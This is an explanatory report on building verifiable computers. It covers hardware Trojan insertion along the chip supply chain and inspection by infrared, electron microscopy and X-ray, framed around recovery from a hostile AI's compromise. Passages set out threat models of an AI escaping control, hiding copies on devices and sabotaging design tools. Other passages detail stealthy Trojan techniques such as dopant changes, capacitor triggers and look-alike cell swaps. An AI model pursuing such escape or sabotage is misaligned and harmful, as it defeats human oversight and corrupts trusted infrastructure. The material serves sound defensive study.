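# Building computers from inspectable hardware: open silicon, old process nodes and discrete logic

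## What it takes to check a computer's hardware

Inspectable hardware is computing equipment whose owner can check, without relying on the manufacturer's word, whether its circuits match a design that people have read. Almost no computer on sale today qualifies. Most buyers have little reason to mind, since they trust the manufacturer, which has a reputation to protect. That would change if a hostile artificial intelligence had gained free access to the world's computers, including those used to design chips and run chip factories. Anyone trying to recover would need at least a few computers they could trust, and it is not obvious where those would come from.

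Software is easier to check than hardware. Programmers can audit a program's source code, the text that people write and read, and compile it again into the instructions a machine executes. But a processor does the compiling, and a processor also runs any program that checks the result. An altered processor can make a file appear to match its audited source when it doesn't. Clean software therefore proves little unless someone can also establish what the chip running it does.

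### From source code to a machine on a desk

A chip is a thin piece of silicon with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, under several layers of metal wiring. A large modern processor has billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so designers describe the circuits in something close to a programming language. This description is called RTL, for register-transfer level. Software turns the RTL into shapes, a factory prints the shapes into silicon, and a series of companies test, package and ship the result.

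A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, and an attacker can introduce one almost anywhere along this route. Many Trojans have two parts: a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the harm. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a paper on changes at the level of single transistors, lists several kinds of harm. The chip may compute something other than it should, become less reliable, or open a hidden channel that leaks data or gives an intruder privileges. Because the triggering condition is rare, a chip with such a Trojan can pass ordinary tests and behave normally in daily use.

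A backdoor can enter a chip's design in the RTL. Few companies write all of their RTL themselves. They buy ready-made blocks from other firms, and a block may already contain a backdoor when they buy it. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) make this point in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, a stage-by-stage study of what an attacker could change by corrupting design software alone. An AI could also edit the RTL directly. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a system in which language models insert test Trojans into RTL as practice material for detection tools.

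The next step is synthesis, in which a program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the connections between them. A standard cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs one logic function, such as combining two signals or storing one bit. A chip repeats the same few hundred kinds of cell many thousands or millions of times. A corrupted synthesis program could slip in extra logic. Designers guard against errors by running a second program that tests whether the netlist is equivalent to the RTL, but this helps only if the attacker hasn't corrupted the second program too. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) considers a library supplier or factory that alters the insides of the cells while preserving their normal function. The equivalence test would miss this change because the netlist would still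 match the designer's RTL.

Further programs add test wiring, place the cells and route the metal between them. The output is the layout, a file of geometric shapes for every layer of the chip, usually in the GDSII format. Tampering at this stage could leave a hidden test port in the finished chip or make the timing reports wrong.

Hashmat and colleagues combine ways of corrupting software with design stages and possible outcomes to list 717 possible attacks, 60 of which they rate highly feasible. The 717 are combinations in a classification, not working exploits, and the team implemented three. It did so on a flow of open-source tools (Yosys for synthesis, OpenLane for the path from RTL to layout, and Magic for the layout itself), concentrating on the outside libraries those tools depend on. A group that wanted to build a checkable chip would naturally use these tools.

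An AI might not need to break into design software, because chip companies have begun to let AI systems operate it. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026), one of the main makers of such software, announced GPT-Synopsys, a joint model with OpenAI. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reported that the model will operate the design tools itself. A week earlier, *Siemens, TSMC advance AI-powered chip design automation* (Evertiq, 2026) described an AI agent that edits a chip's layout to repair violations of the factory's geometric rules. AI systems are beginning to check designs too. In July, Synopsys (2026) presented an autonomous agent, built with Nvidia's technology, that covers the whole cycle of verifying a chip design.

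These are ordinary commercial products, and none of the announcements concerns sabotage, but they show that AI systems have, or will soon have, the access that sabotage would require. According to *AI加速晶片開發* (林, 2026), GPT-Synopsys's output must pass Synopsys's conventional verification tools, and human engineers must approve it. These checks should catch a model's mistakes, but it is much less clear whether they would stop an AI that had also gained access to the computers running the verification tools.

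Most chip design firms own no factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, which makes chips from other companies' designs. The layout becomes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. Somebody could swap or edit the layout file in transit, or the masks made from it. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang (2019) reports that he edited chip masks professionally and found chips "surprisingly malleable" even after the design had gone to the factory.

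The foundry then builds up the wafer layer by layer. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and named by a length, such as 130 nanometres (nm). Smaller nodes fit more transistors into the same area, so an inspector has smaller features to look for. Computers control the machinery, and some manufacturers now use AI too. Intel has used several AI agents to manage key factory equipment for eight months, and they find anomalies 30% faster than before, according to *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026). Samsung now shares live process data with its equipment and parts suppliers and hopes eventually to run factories without staff, as *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (TechNews, 2026) reports. Each such link adds a computer or a company through which an intruder might reach the production line.

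After the wafer is made, chips are tested, packaged and delivered with less scrutiny than an outsider might expect. According to Huang (2024) in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, factory staff normally check a component by looking at the lettering on top and the finish of the plastic. Almost nobody looks at the wires inside. Shipping security depends on tracking numbers and tamper-evident tape, and anyone can buy most of these tapes by the roll on grey markets. Couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers all handle the goods. An attacker can also buy a product, modify it, and return it in its original box for the shop to sell again. After delivery, an intruder who has a little time alone with the computer can still tamper with it, which security engineers call an "evil maid" attack.

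### Why a published design does not settle the matter

Huang, who built the open-source laptop Novena with Sean Cross, concluded that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", although the press had presented Novena as a more trustworthy computer. Publishing a design lets experts look for Trojans in it, as they do with open-source software. But Huang argues that users can check a hash to confirm that their copy of a program matches the published one, and that they have no equivalent check for hardware.

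Software can be checked with a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short string of symbols that changes completely if one character of the file changes. Programmers on a shared project hash each contribution along with the hashes of earlier ones, so changing an old contribution changes every later hash. Where a project supports reproducible builds, anyone can compile the published source and confirm that the result is identical, bit for bit, to the distributed program. The Linux kernel has more than 25 million lines of code, and hardly any of its users have read them. They can still benefit from other people's audits, because a hash lets them confirm that their copy matches the audited version. A computer can also make this comparison immediately before it runs the program, which leaves an attacker very little time to interfere.

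Nothing comparable exists for a chip. Huang points out that publishing the complete masks of a billion-transistor processor would achieve nothing without a practical way to compare them with the processor in one's hand. In 2019 the available methods were to strip a chip down layer by layer under a scanning electron microscope, which destroys it, or to use an X-ray instrument the size of a building. Huang's own infrared technique, IRIS, has since made a partial check possible on a working chip. An inspector who destroys one chip must assume that its neighbour from the same wafer is the same. Security engineers describe this as a gap between time of check and time of use. The gap can be a fraction of a second for software, but for hardware it may last months, as the hardware passes through a factory, several couriers and a warehouse.

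Checking software depends on trusting the hardware, since hardware computes the hashes. An altered processor could produce a false hash that makes bad code look identical to good code, and the software's guarantees would then fail too. A chip's own test results can't prove that it is unaltered either. Factories test finished chips through scan chains, wiring that links a chip's registers so that a tester can set and read their contents, but Huang notes that a malicious circuit could produce correct outputs during the test.

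"Precisely as trustworthy" seems too strong if it means that publication is useless. In *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, a talk with Cross and Tom Marble, Huang says more carefully that open source is necessary for trustworthy hardware but far from sufficient. A published design gives the inspector something to compare the chip with, but the inspector still has to make the comparison.

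### Huang's three principles

Huang's 2019 essay draws three principles from this. The first is that complexity makes hardware harder to verify. Users can't compare hashes to confirm that their own hardware matches a copy an expert has checked, so they have to rely on their eyes, and any tool that helps them see more must itself be verified. Huang expects the cost and difficulty of checking to rise steeply with each step away from the unaided senses. The ideal is a device that a non-technical owner can check alone, or with help from a friend or a friend's friend.

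Second, the check must cover the entire system. A sound processor gives little protection if the keyboard records what its owner types or the display controller copies the screen. Third, users should be able to verify the hardware and then seal it themselves. If a central authority verifies the hardware and generates the secret keys, attackers can still tamper with the device at any step between that authority and the user. Without a seal, the owner would have to repeat the whole inspection each time the device had been out of sight.

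Together, these principles limit what a computer can do. Huang concludes that a designer who puts trustworthiness first has to choose a few functions and build the smallest verifiable product around them. The Betrusted project put this into practice and later produced a handheld computer named Precursor. It set out to offer secure text and voice chat, login codes and storage for digital currency, but not web browsing. Huang wanted private conversations with friends, whereas a hospital or an electricity grid trying to restart would need many more functions. It would also struggle to have every user inspect every machine, so users would probably have to delegate some of the checking and accept some of the risk that Huang warns about.

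### What others have proposed for an AI compromise

Very little published work deals with rebuilding computers after a hostile AI has got into them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes close, with a framework for responding when an AI escapes human control. A contained AI might have hidden copies of itself on consumer devices, ready to restart once people relaxed their precautions. Replacing the network and computing infrastructure would give "nearly complete confidence" that the threat was gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks this is unlikely to happen unless the damage had approached an existential scale. The paper does not explain how to obtain clean replacements, though that confidence seems to depend on having them.

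*Safe Development of Hacker-AI Countermeasures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes more pessimistically that an AI skilled at hacking may already be on the developers' own machines, and that they cannot detect its sabotage as it happens. It proposes making sabotage discoverable later. Different developers would independently compile the same open code, compare the results, and write them to media that nobody can alter afterwards, such as CDs, so that a trustworthy device could check them even if no such device exists yet. That device would be deliberately primitive. It would run one task at a time on a simple processor (the post suggests RISC-V, a free, published instruction set), keep programs and data in separate memory, and have no network connection. People would carry finished work to one another by hand. The author believes factories could make such hardware quickly and without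 advanced equipment, but would be "very surprised" if defenders succeeded after starting only once an attack had begun. The post reports no trial of the proposal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that for rival states to trust a single data centre, they would need confidence in every company along the chip supply chain, which might take years to establish. Open processors offer some precedent but perform far worse than current AI hardware. The paper allows that several layers of standard security might suffice even if the chips are insecure. In *Hardware that is Less Untrusted*, an essay from a workshop on communication in nuclear crises, Minnich sees no point in building on a foundation "compromised at all levels" and wants to start again from the logic gates.

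### Three conditions

A route to checkable hardware has to meet three conditions, and it can fail on any one of them.

People must be able to read the design, so it has to be published in full. When Huang and Cross vetted the parts for Novena, they found that every modern computer has to run several pieces of closed code to start up. Size also matters, and Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, note that industrial chips often have hundreds of thousands to millions of nets (individual connections). When they planted Trojan-like patterns in designs of that scale, leading machine-learning detectors missed them. The detectors might do better with different training, but for now a design can be public and still be too large to read in practice.

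Somebody must also be able to compare the physical chip with its design. The best evidence comes from examining the chip that will be used, after it has arrived and shortly before use. Evidence from other chips in the batch is indirect, and only as strong as the reasons for thinking the batch is uniform.

Finally, the tools for both jobs must be trustworthy, from the synthesis program to the microscope and the computer that processes its pictures. This is the hardest condition to satisfy completely. *Turtles All the Way Down*, an essay on building a more trustworthy computer from scratch, concedes that the builder has to start trusting the tools at some point. To lower the risk, it suggests downloading the chip's source code from many repositories and comparing the copies, then buying parts at random from several makers, in different countries and at different times. This is good advice against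 an attacker who cannot tamper with every source. But a hostile AI with wide access might have altered every online copy in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the change. Copies stored offline before the incident would then be far more useful than a larger number of fresh downloads, and a tool simple enough for a person to check by eye would be more useful than a better one that needs a modern computer to run.

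## Inspecting a finished chip with light, electrons and X-rays

To compare a finished chip with its layout, an inspector needs a picture of its circuits. Infrared light can image them through the back of the chip and leave it working, but the picture is coarse. An electron microscope gives a much sharper picture, but only of a surface, so the inspector has to destroy the chip by grinding it open. X-rays can in principle image the whole stack of wiring at once, though so far researchers have done this only for areas much smaller than a chip.

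### How small a detail light can show

Light spreads slightly as it passes through a lens, an effect called diffraction. Two details that lie too close together therefore merge into one blur, however well someone has made the lens. The smallest separation a microscope can show, d, follows from a formula named after the physicist Ernst Abbe:

d = λ / (2 NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. A lens working in air cannot exceed an NA of 1, and very good ones reach about 0.9. For green light (550 nm) and an NA of 0.9, the formula gives 550 / 1.8, or about 306 nm. For infrared light of 1050 nm and an NA of 0.85, it gives 1050 / 1.7, or about 618 nm. For a longer infrared wavelength of 6 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) and an NA of 0.5, IRsweep's *highly spatially resolved 15µm measurements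 with the IRis F1* (2022) gives a limit of 6 µm, about ten times coarser than the 618 nm limit.

Most of what an inspector has to see is larger than the length in a process node's name, so these limits are less restrictive than they seem beside 130 nm or 28 nm. The 130 nm chip imaged with X-rays in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) has wires 160 nm wide, so the pattern repeats every 320 nm if the gaps are equally wide. Standard cells are much larger than wires. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) gives the height of a common type of logic cell at the 28 nm node as 0.8 µm, nearly thirty times 28 nm. At the 130 nm node, a cell is around 3 µm tall.

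Whether a node can be inspected optically therefore depends on what the inspector wants to check. At 130 nm and above, infrared light can separate one cell from the next, so an inspector can count cells and compare their positions with the layout. At 28 nm, a cell is barely larger than the 618 nm limit, and neighbouring cells blur together. Following individual wires is harder. Green light could at best just separate the finest wires at 130 nm, and it doesn't pass through silicon, so an inspector would have to open the chip and strip off the upper layers. Infrared light can separate wires only if their pattern repeats every 618 nm or more. If wire spacing scales with the node's name, that means a node of roughly 250 nm or older.

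Drawing everything larger doesn't solve this problem by itself. Adam Joseph, a reader of Huang's blog, pointed out that at 180 nm a designer can double or quadruple the size of almost an entire design and accept a slower chip. Huang replied that an attacker could still add a few cells of the minimum size to the mask and the factory would print them, so the inspector must look for the smallest circuit the factory can make. Joseph then suggested covering all unused areas with metal in the lowest wiring layer, which would leave the attacker's small cells with nothing to connect to. That seems a sensible precaution, provided the inspector can confirm that the metal is there.

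### Infrared pictures of a working chip

Silicon is opaque to visible light, but it becomes transparent between 1000 and 1100 nm, and beyond 1100 nm it is about as clear as window glass. IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ) uses this transparency to inspect a chip while it stays on its circuit board. Many chips are now mounted face down, with the plain back of the silicon exposed. An inspector shines infrared light into the back, and the light reflects off the lowest metal layer, just beyond the transistors, and returns to a camera.

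An ordinary camera can take the picture, although its silicon sensor responds poorly at these wavelengths. Huang estimates that at 1000 nm a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and that 0.3 mm of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore about a hundred times weaker than in visible light, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds can make up for this. The infrared-blocking filter that manufacturers fit to cameras also has to be removed. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Huang did this to an inspection camera costing about $180 and lit the chip with LEDs of 1050 to 1070 nm. Glare from the chip's outer surface obscured the picture at shorter wavelengths, and the camera was not sensitive enough beyond 1100 nm. Commercial machines that photograph chips through the back cost six or seven figures.

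The early pictures showed a touchscreen controller on an iPhone circuit board. Huang could identify its memory blocks and data converters but not its individual logic gates, the small circuits that each perform one logical operation. Huang also had to focus each picture by hand and pick the sharp ones from dozens of failures.

A year later Huang had automated the process. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, the operator indicates three corners of a chip, and the machine then scans the whole area at a few seconds per square millimetre. The camera and microscope ride on an open-source motion platform with steps of about 10 µm, which is too coarse for focusing because the lens keeps only about 8.5 µm of depth sharp. *A Kinematically Coupled, Nanometer-Resolution Piezo Focus Stage* (Huang, 2024) describes a finer focusing stage, built for a few hundred dollars from glass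 craft beads and vibration actuators that cost about $20 each. A computer moves two lamps around the chip because its fine structures scatter light like a hologram, so the image changes with the angle of the light.

Each photograph covers a patch 0.8 mm wide, so a chip of a couple of dozen square millimetres needs a few hundred of them. Ordinary panorama software fails to join these photographs because it relies on distinctive features, and a chip consists largely of repeated ones. Huang wrote a program that slides each photograph over its neighbour until the overlap matches. The resulting images have 4.75 pixels per micrometre, but the lens can't resolve detail as small as a pixel. If the scanner's 10× lens has the usual numerical aperture for that magnification, about 0.25 to 0.3, the formula gives a resolution of around 2 µm. Reaching 618 nm would take a stronger lens, which would have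 a smaller field of view and therefore require more photographs.

Even so, this is enough for a useful check at 130 nm. Huang scanned a chip made with SKY130, an openly published process design kit, and laid the design files over the picture. Each mottled dot corresponded to a logic gate, a flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) or a filler cell, which occupies space not needed for logic. Huang concluded that IRIS has "a reasonable chance" of counting every gate on such a chip. The software for recognising and counting gates automatically was still unfinished in 2024, so the overlay shows that the cells are visible but doesn't measure how reliably an inspector would catch a Trojan.

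On a 22 nm chip, the same machine showed each gate as only a few pixels. Huang estimates that IRIS could still limit hidden extra logic to a couple of dozen flip-flops. This is a much weaker assurance than a gate count, since 24 flip-flops are enough to build a counter that waits for more than 16 million clock ticks. The comparison slightly favored the 130 nm chip because its back had a mirror polish, while the back of the 22 nm chip was only ground, leaving ridges that blurred the picture. Polishing is common, but a buyer has to ask for it.

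Memory is easier to check than logic because it is regular. Huang (2026), in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, examined the memory of the Baochip-1x, a partly open 22 nm chip packaged to allow this kind of inspection. The storage cells were too small to see, but the blocks were obvious and so were their columns, because each column has its own larger supporting circuits. An attacker could not add a block or widen an existing one unnoticed. Individual rows were not visible, and Huang thought an attacker with enough factory access to customise a block might hide one extra row. Huang called detecting that row at 22 nm "a coin toss", though one that would probably succeed. Huang expects inspection to reduce the amount of memory an attacker could conceal from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes. Many of the pictures came from a commercial laser-scanning machine,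 but Huang's home-built scanner can show many of the same details with less contrast.

IRIS reveals little of the upper wiring, so an attacker who only rerouted wires there could escape notice. It also fails on chips that carry power wiring across the back, as some of the most advanced processors now do, because the metal blocks the light. Better lenses would solve neither problem, but they might extend the gate count to smaller nodes. One reader of the blog passed on a suggestion that a silicon lens pressed against the chip might resolve 50 to 65 nm. Silicon's refractive index of about 3.5 raises the highest possible NA to 3.5, which gives a resolution of 150 nm at a wavelength of 1050 nm. Special scanning methods can improve on that somewhat, but 50 nm looks optimistic. Huang liked the idea but didn't know whether anyone could make such a lens cheaply.

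### Electron microscopes and the test with 40 altered cells

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and builds a picture point by point. The electrons' wavelength is far below a nanometre, so diffraction is no obstacle, and an SEM can show the transistors of any current node. But the electrons hardly penetrate the surface, so the inspector must remove everything that covers the layer of interest.

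The most informative trial of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how efficiently an inspector could find Trojans in full-sized chips as the node shrinks. They used four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, with 3,410,580 cells in total. A red team made ten changes per chip at random positions. In four of the ten, a logic cell stood where the design had only filler, and in the other six, one type of logic cell had replaced another, such as a NOR gate in place of a NAND gate. A blue team had to find the changes without knowing where they were.

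The factory had already made the chips, so the red team could not alter the silicon. It altered the design files instead, All About Circuits reported. The blue team then compared a genuine chip with an altered design, which is equivalent to comparing a tampered chip with a genuine design.

The blue team milled away the package from the back, dissolved the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed underside of the lowest layer, which contains the cells. It joined the thousands of pictures into one image, aligned this with the layout, and cropped out the image of each cell. Errors in joining the pictures had stretched the combined image into a slight trapezoid, so the team had to correct its shape as well as shift and rotate it.

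Two programs then searched for changes. Logic cells have vias, small metal plugs that connect one layer to the next, which appear as spots in the pictures. The first program looked for these spots wherever the design specified filler. The second compared each logic cell with a reference picture of its supposed type and flagged those that differed.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
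| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Microscope hours per mm² | 16 | 12 | 50 | 37 |
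| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The 517 false alarms, 360 of them at 28 nm, were a tiny share of 3.4 million cells, and a person could look through a few hundred small pictures in a day. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, which suggests that cleaner preparation would remove many of them.

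The results don't worsen steadily as the node shrinks. The 90 nm chip produced far more false alarms than the 65 or 40 nm chips, so something other than feature size must have mattered. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* points out that the experiment could not separate the effect of small features from the effects of image quality, how the red team chose its changes, and the cell library each chip used. Puschner and colleagues expect that a better microscope and better software would improve detection at 28 nm. The three misses are weak evidence that the method cannot work at 28 nm.

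In another respect, the test may have been too easy. The red team chose its positions at random, but an attacker could choose the swap that is hardest to see. The pictures covered only the cell layer, not the wiring above it. Puschner and colleagues also assume that the original layout has no backdoors, which a defender could not safely assume if an AI had had access to the design tools.

The time needed to image a chip depends heavily on the microscope's settings. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from about two minutes to almost 31 days for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 mm. An inspector will want the quickest setting that still distinguishes one type of cell from another, and larger cells allow quicker settings. For old nodes, this speed probably matters more than the microscope's finest resolution, which they don't need.

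### X-rays

X-rays are useful for inspecting chips because they have short wavelengths and pass through the chip. The kind used at airports passes through silicon too easily to show much more than the chip's outline and the wires attached to it. To image the circuits, researchers use ptychography. They direct a narrow, very regular X-ray beam at a series of overlapping spots, and a detector records how the sample scatters the beam at each one. A computer then works out what structure would produce all the recorded patterns. Repeating this from many angles yields a three-dimensional image. The beam usually comes from a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator.

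Until recently ptychography could resolve about 15 nm. In 2024 Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached 4 nm on a sample from a commercial 7 nm node chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) explains that they replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, which let them detect and correct a slight wobble in the beam. The image showed individual transistors. The X-rays did not destroy the sample, but preparing it destroyed the chip. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes the sample as less than 5 µm across and cut from the chip with an ion beam.

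The method recorded 14,000 resolution elements a second, 170 times faster than before. Each element is a cube 4 nm on each side, the smallest volume the image can distinguish. A piece of circuitry 1 mm square and 10 µm deep has a volume of 10 million cubic micrometres, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ such cubes. Imaging it at that rate would take roughly 350 years. The experiment took 40 hours, long enough at that rate to image about 130 cubic micrometres.

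Brighter X-rays will shorten the scan. *SLS-2*, a plan for upgrading the Swiss synchrotron, projected about 40 times more of the regular, high-energy X-rays that ptychography needs, and Physics Today reported that the 40 hours could in theory shrink to one. The 350 years would then become about nine. Accepting less detail would save even more time, because the number of elements falls with the cube of their size. Using 80 nm cubes, which are sufficient for many features of a 130 nm chip, would leave 8,000 times fewer elements to image. At the original rate of 14,000 a second, that would take 16 days.

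Faster scans at lower resolution already exist. At Britain's Diamond Light Source, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia scanned a cube 20 µm on each side in under three hours (*High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, 2022). At that pace, the same square millimetre, 10 µm deep, would take about five months. They also recorded flat images at up to 273 square micrometres a second, or 1 mm² in about an hour. A flat image superimposes all the layers of a chip, but an inspector could calculate from the layout how that image should look, and might find some kinds of tampering by comparing the two.

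Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are still too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They planned to speed them up by using the fact that chips are made of flat layers, which should also reduce the X-ray dose and the damage it does.

Computing time is also an obstacle. *BeST* (Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues, 2026) describes the imaging of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg. The usual approach, reconstructing each view separately and then combining them, gave an unusable picture because of small errors in the recorded beam positions. A new method fitted one three-dimensional model to all the measurements and recovered the wiring, with a measured sharpness of about 23 nm at selected edges. The model covered a region about 42 µm square and 6 µm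 deep and took 35 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A square millimetre contains about 560 such regions, which would take that processor more than two years. Many processors could share the work, but they would be modern AI chips, the kind a defender has most reason to distrust.

With a laboratory instrument, the inspector would at least not have to send chips to a synchrotron. Fonseca and colleagues built one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology from a modified electron microscope. The electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip and produces X-rays very close to the circuits, and a detector outside the vacuum chamber records their greatly magnified shadow. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, had already shown that this works without cutting the region of interest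 out of the larger circuit. Fonseca's new detector made imaging 20 times faster. In just over ten hours, the team imaged a region of about 25 by 10 µm at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm and clearly resolved the 160 nm wires. Less than two hours of data would have given almost the same image.

A square millimetre holds 4,000 regions of that size, which would take about 11 months at two hours each, or about four and a half years at ten. The instrument still resolves much finer detail than most commercial X-ray tools, which Fonseca and colleagues put at 300 nm to 1 µm. They say the semiconductor industry has no good option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm in its own laboratories, and they expect their next version to double the resolution. But they too thinned the chip, leaving six layers of circuitry and 8.6 µm of silicon, so only the X-ray step is non-destructive.

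### From a square millimetre to a whole chip

A small processor might occupy 20 mm². The chip's owner can scan that area with IRIS in minutes, and repeat the scan whenever there is reason for doubt. At the speeds Puschner and colleagues achieved, one electron microscope would need about ten days for such a chip at 65 nm and a month at 28 nm, though several microscopes could divide the area. The laboratory X-ray instrument would need about 18 years even at its faster setting. For now, X-rays are useful for examining a suspicious spot that another method has found. An inspector who needs to see every cell at a small node has to sacrifice a chip and image it with an electron microscope.

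All these methods except visible-light microscopy depend on a computer somewhere. Electron microscopy needs software to join the pictures and compare them with the layout, and X-ray imaging needs a computer to calculate the image. IRIS needs less computing, but people can't see light of 1050 nm, so the inspector relies on a digital camera with chips of its own. A tampered camera would have to recognise the circuit and convincingly remove the Trojan from the image, which is much harder to arrange in a simple camera than in a workstation running the comparison software. With visible light, inspectors can look through the microscope themselves, but the chip must be opened and have features of several hundred nanometres.

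## What inspection misses, and how testing and sampling help

An inspector works out what a chip's circuits do from the shapes in an image of the chip. This is usually safe because different circuits look different. But an attacker who knows how the inspector works can look for circuits that behave differently and look the same, and researchers have found several. Many of them would show up in an electrical test, so a defender gains a lot from using both inspection and testing.

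### Changes that leave the shapes alone

To make transistors, a factory dopes the silicon by adding small amounts of other elements. Some dopants give the silicon spare electrons (n-type) and others leave it short of them (p-type), and a transistor needs each type in the right place. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) showed that changing the type in parts of an existing logic gate can permanently fix its output at one value without altering the wires or the outlines of the transistors. Some companies already use a similar technique to hide circuits from people who might copy them, so factories can make such changes.

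The team's main example was a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such numbers as secret keys, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Becker and colleagues altered the design so that an attacker would have to guess only n unknown bits, and they could choose n. If n is 32, there are about four billion possible keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. The output still looks random to everyone else because the generator's last step is encryption. The altered design passed the generator's built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness.

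Becker and colleagues thought such changes would be almost invisible under a microscope. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, found that an electron microscope does show them. On a test chip built on the same principle, the metal contacts appeared brighter or darker depending on the doping beneath them. However, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* notes that taking uniformly good images of this kind across a whole chip would probably be expensive and difficult. An inspector could more easily check the doping in a few critical places, such as the random number generator.

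An attacker can also make a wire too thin, so that the chip fails early. This doesn't show in the transistor layer, but in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues expect that it would be easy to detect with tests that artificially age the chip or measure its supply current.

### A trigger the size of one gate

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, slides for a 2016 talk) describes a dilemma for attackers. A Trojan that is always active can be tiny, but testing will find it. One that waits for a rare event can get through testing, but it needs extra logic to recognise the event, which visual inspection or measurements of the chip's power use can reveal.

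Yang and colleagues looked for a Trojan that is both small and quiet. A digital trigger that counts events takes hundreds of gates. The trigger in *A2* instead uses a capacitor and a few transistors, which together fit in the space of a single gate. The capacitor collects a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches. When it is full, the circuit forces one flip-flop to a chosen value, which might record whether the running program has full control of the processor. The team built the backdoor into a real chip, according to Communications of the ACM.

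This Trojan still adds an object to a space that the design leaves empty. Puschner and colleagues' blue team found every cell added in such spaces, so a full inspection with an electron microscope would probably find this Trojan too. Infrared inspection might find it at 130 nm, but has little chance at 22 nm. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes building a detector into the chip. Becker and colleagues point out that an attacker in the factory can also alter built-in detectors.

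### Cells that look alike and do the opposite

Swapping one ordinary cell for another adds nothing to the chip. Puschner and colleagues' red team chose its swaps at random, and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* examines what a more careful attacker could do. It uses the published microscope images of the same four chips to compare every pair of cell types with different functions but the same width, since a wider or narrower cell would not fit the gap.

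The researchers compared only the vias, which appear as bright spots. For each cell type, they took 50 examples from the chip, lined them up, and kept the spots that appeared in most of them. This removed dust and noise and left a clean map. They then laid one map over another and calculated the share of vias that matched. If 12 of 16 vias match, the similarity is 0.75, and a score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

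| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Highest similarity | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identical pairs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Red team's replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

All four libraries contained pairs of cells whose vias were identical or nearly so, and most of these pairs were logical opposites. At 28 nm, some inverters, which turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, have vias in the same places as buffers, which pass their input on unchanged. The same is true of some XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, and XNOR gates, which output 1 when the inputs agree. At 40 nm, the identical pair was a cell that always supplies a 1 and a cell that always supplies a 0. A sharper image of the vias would not help an inspector tell identical pairs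 apart.

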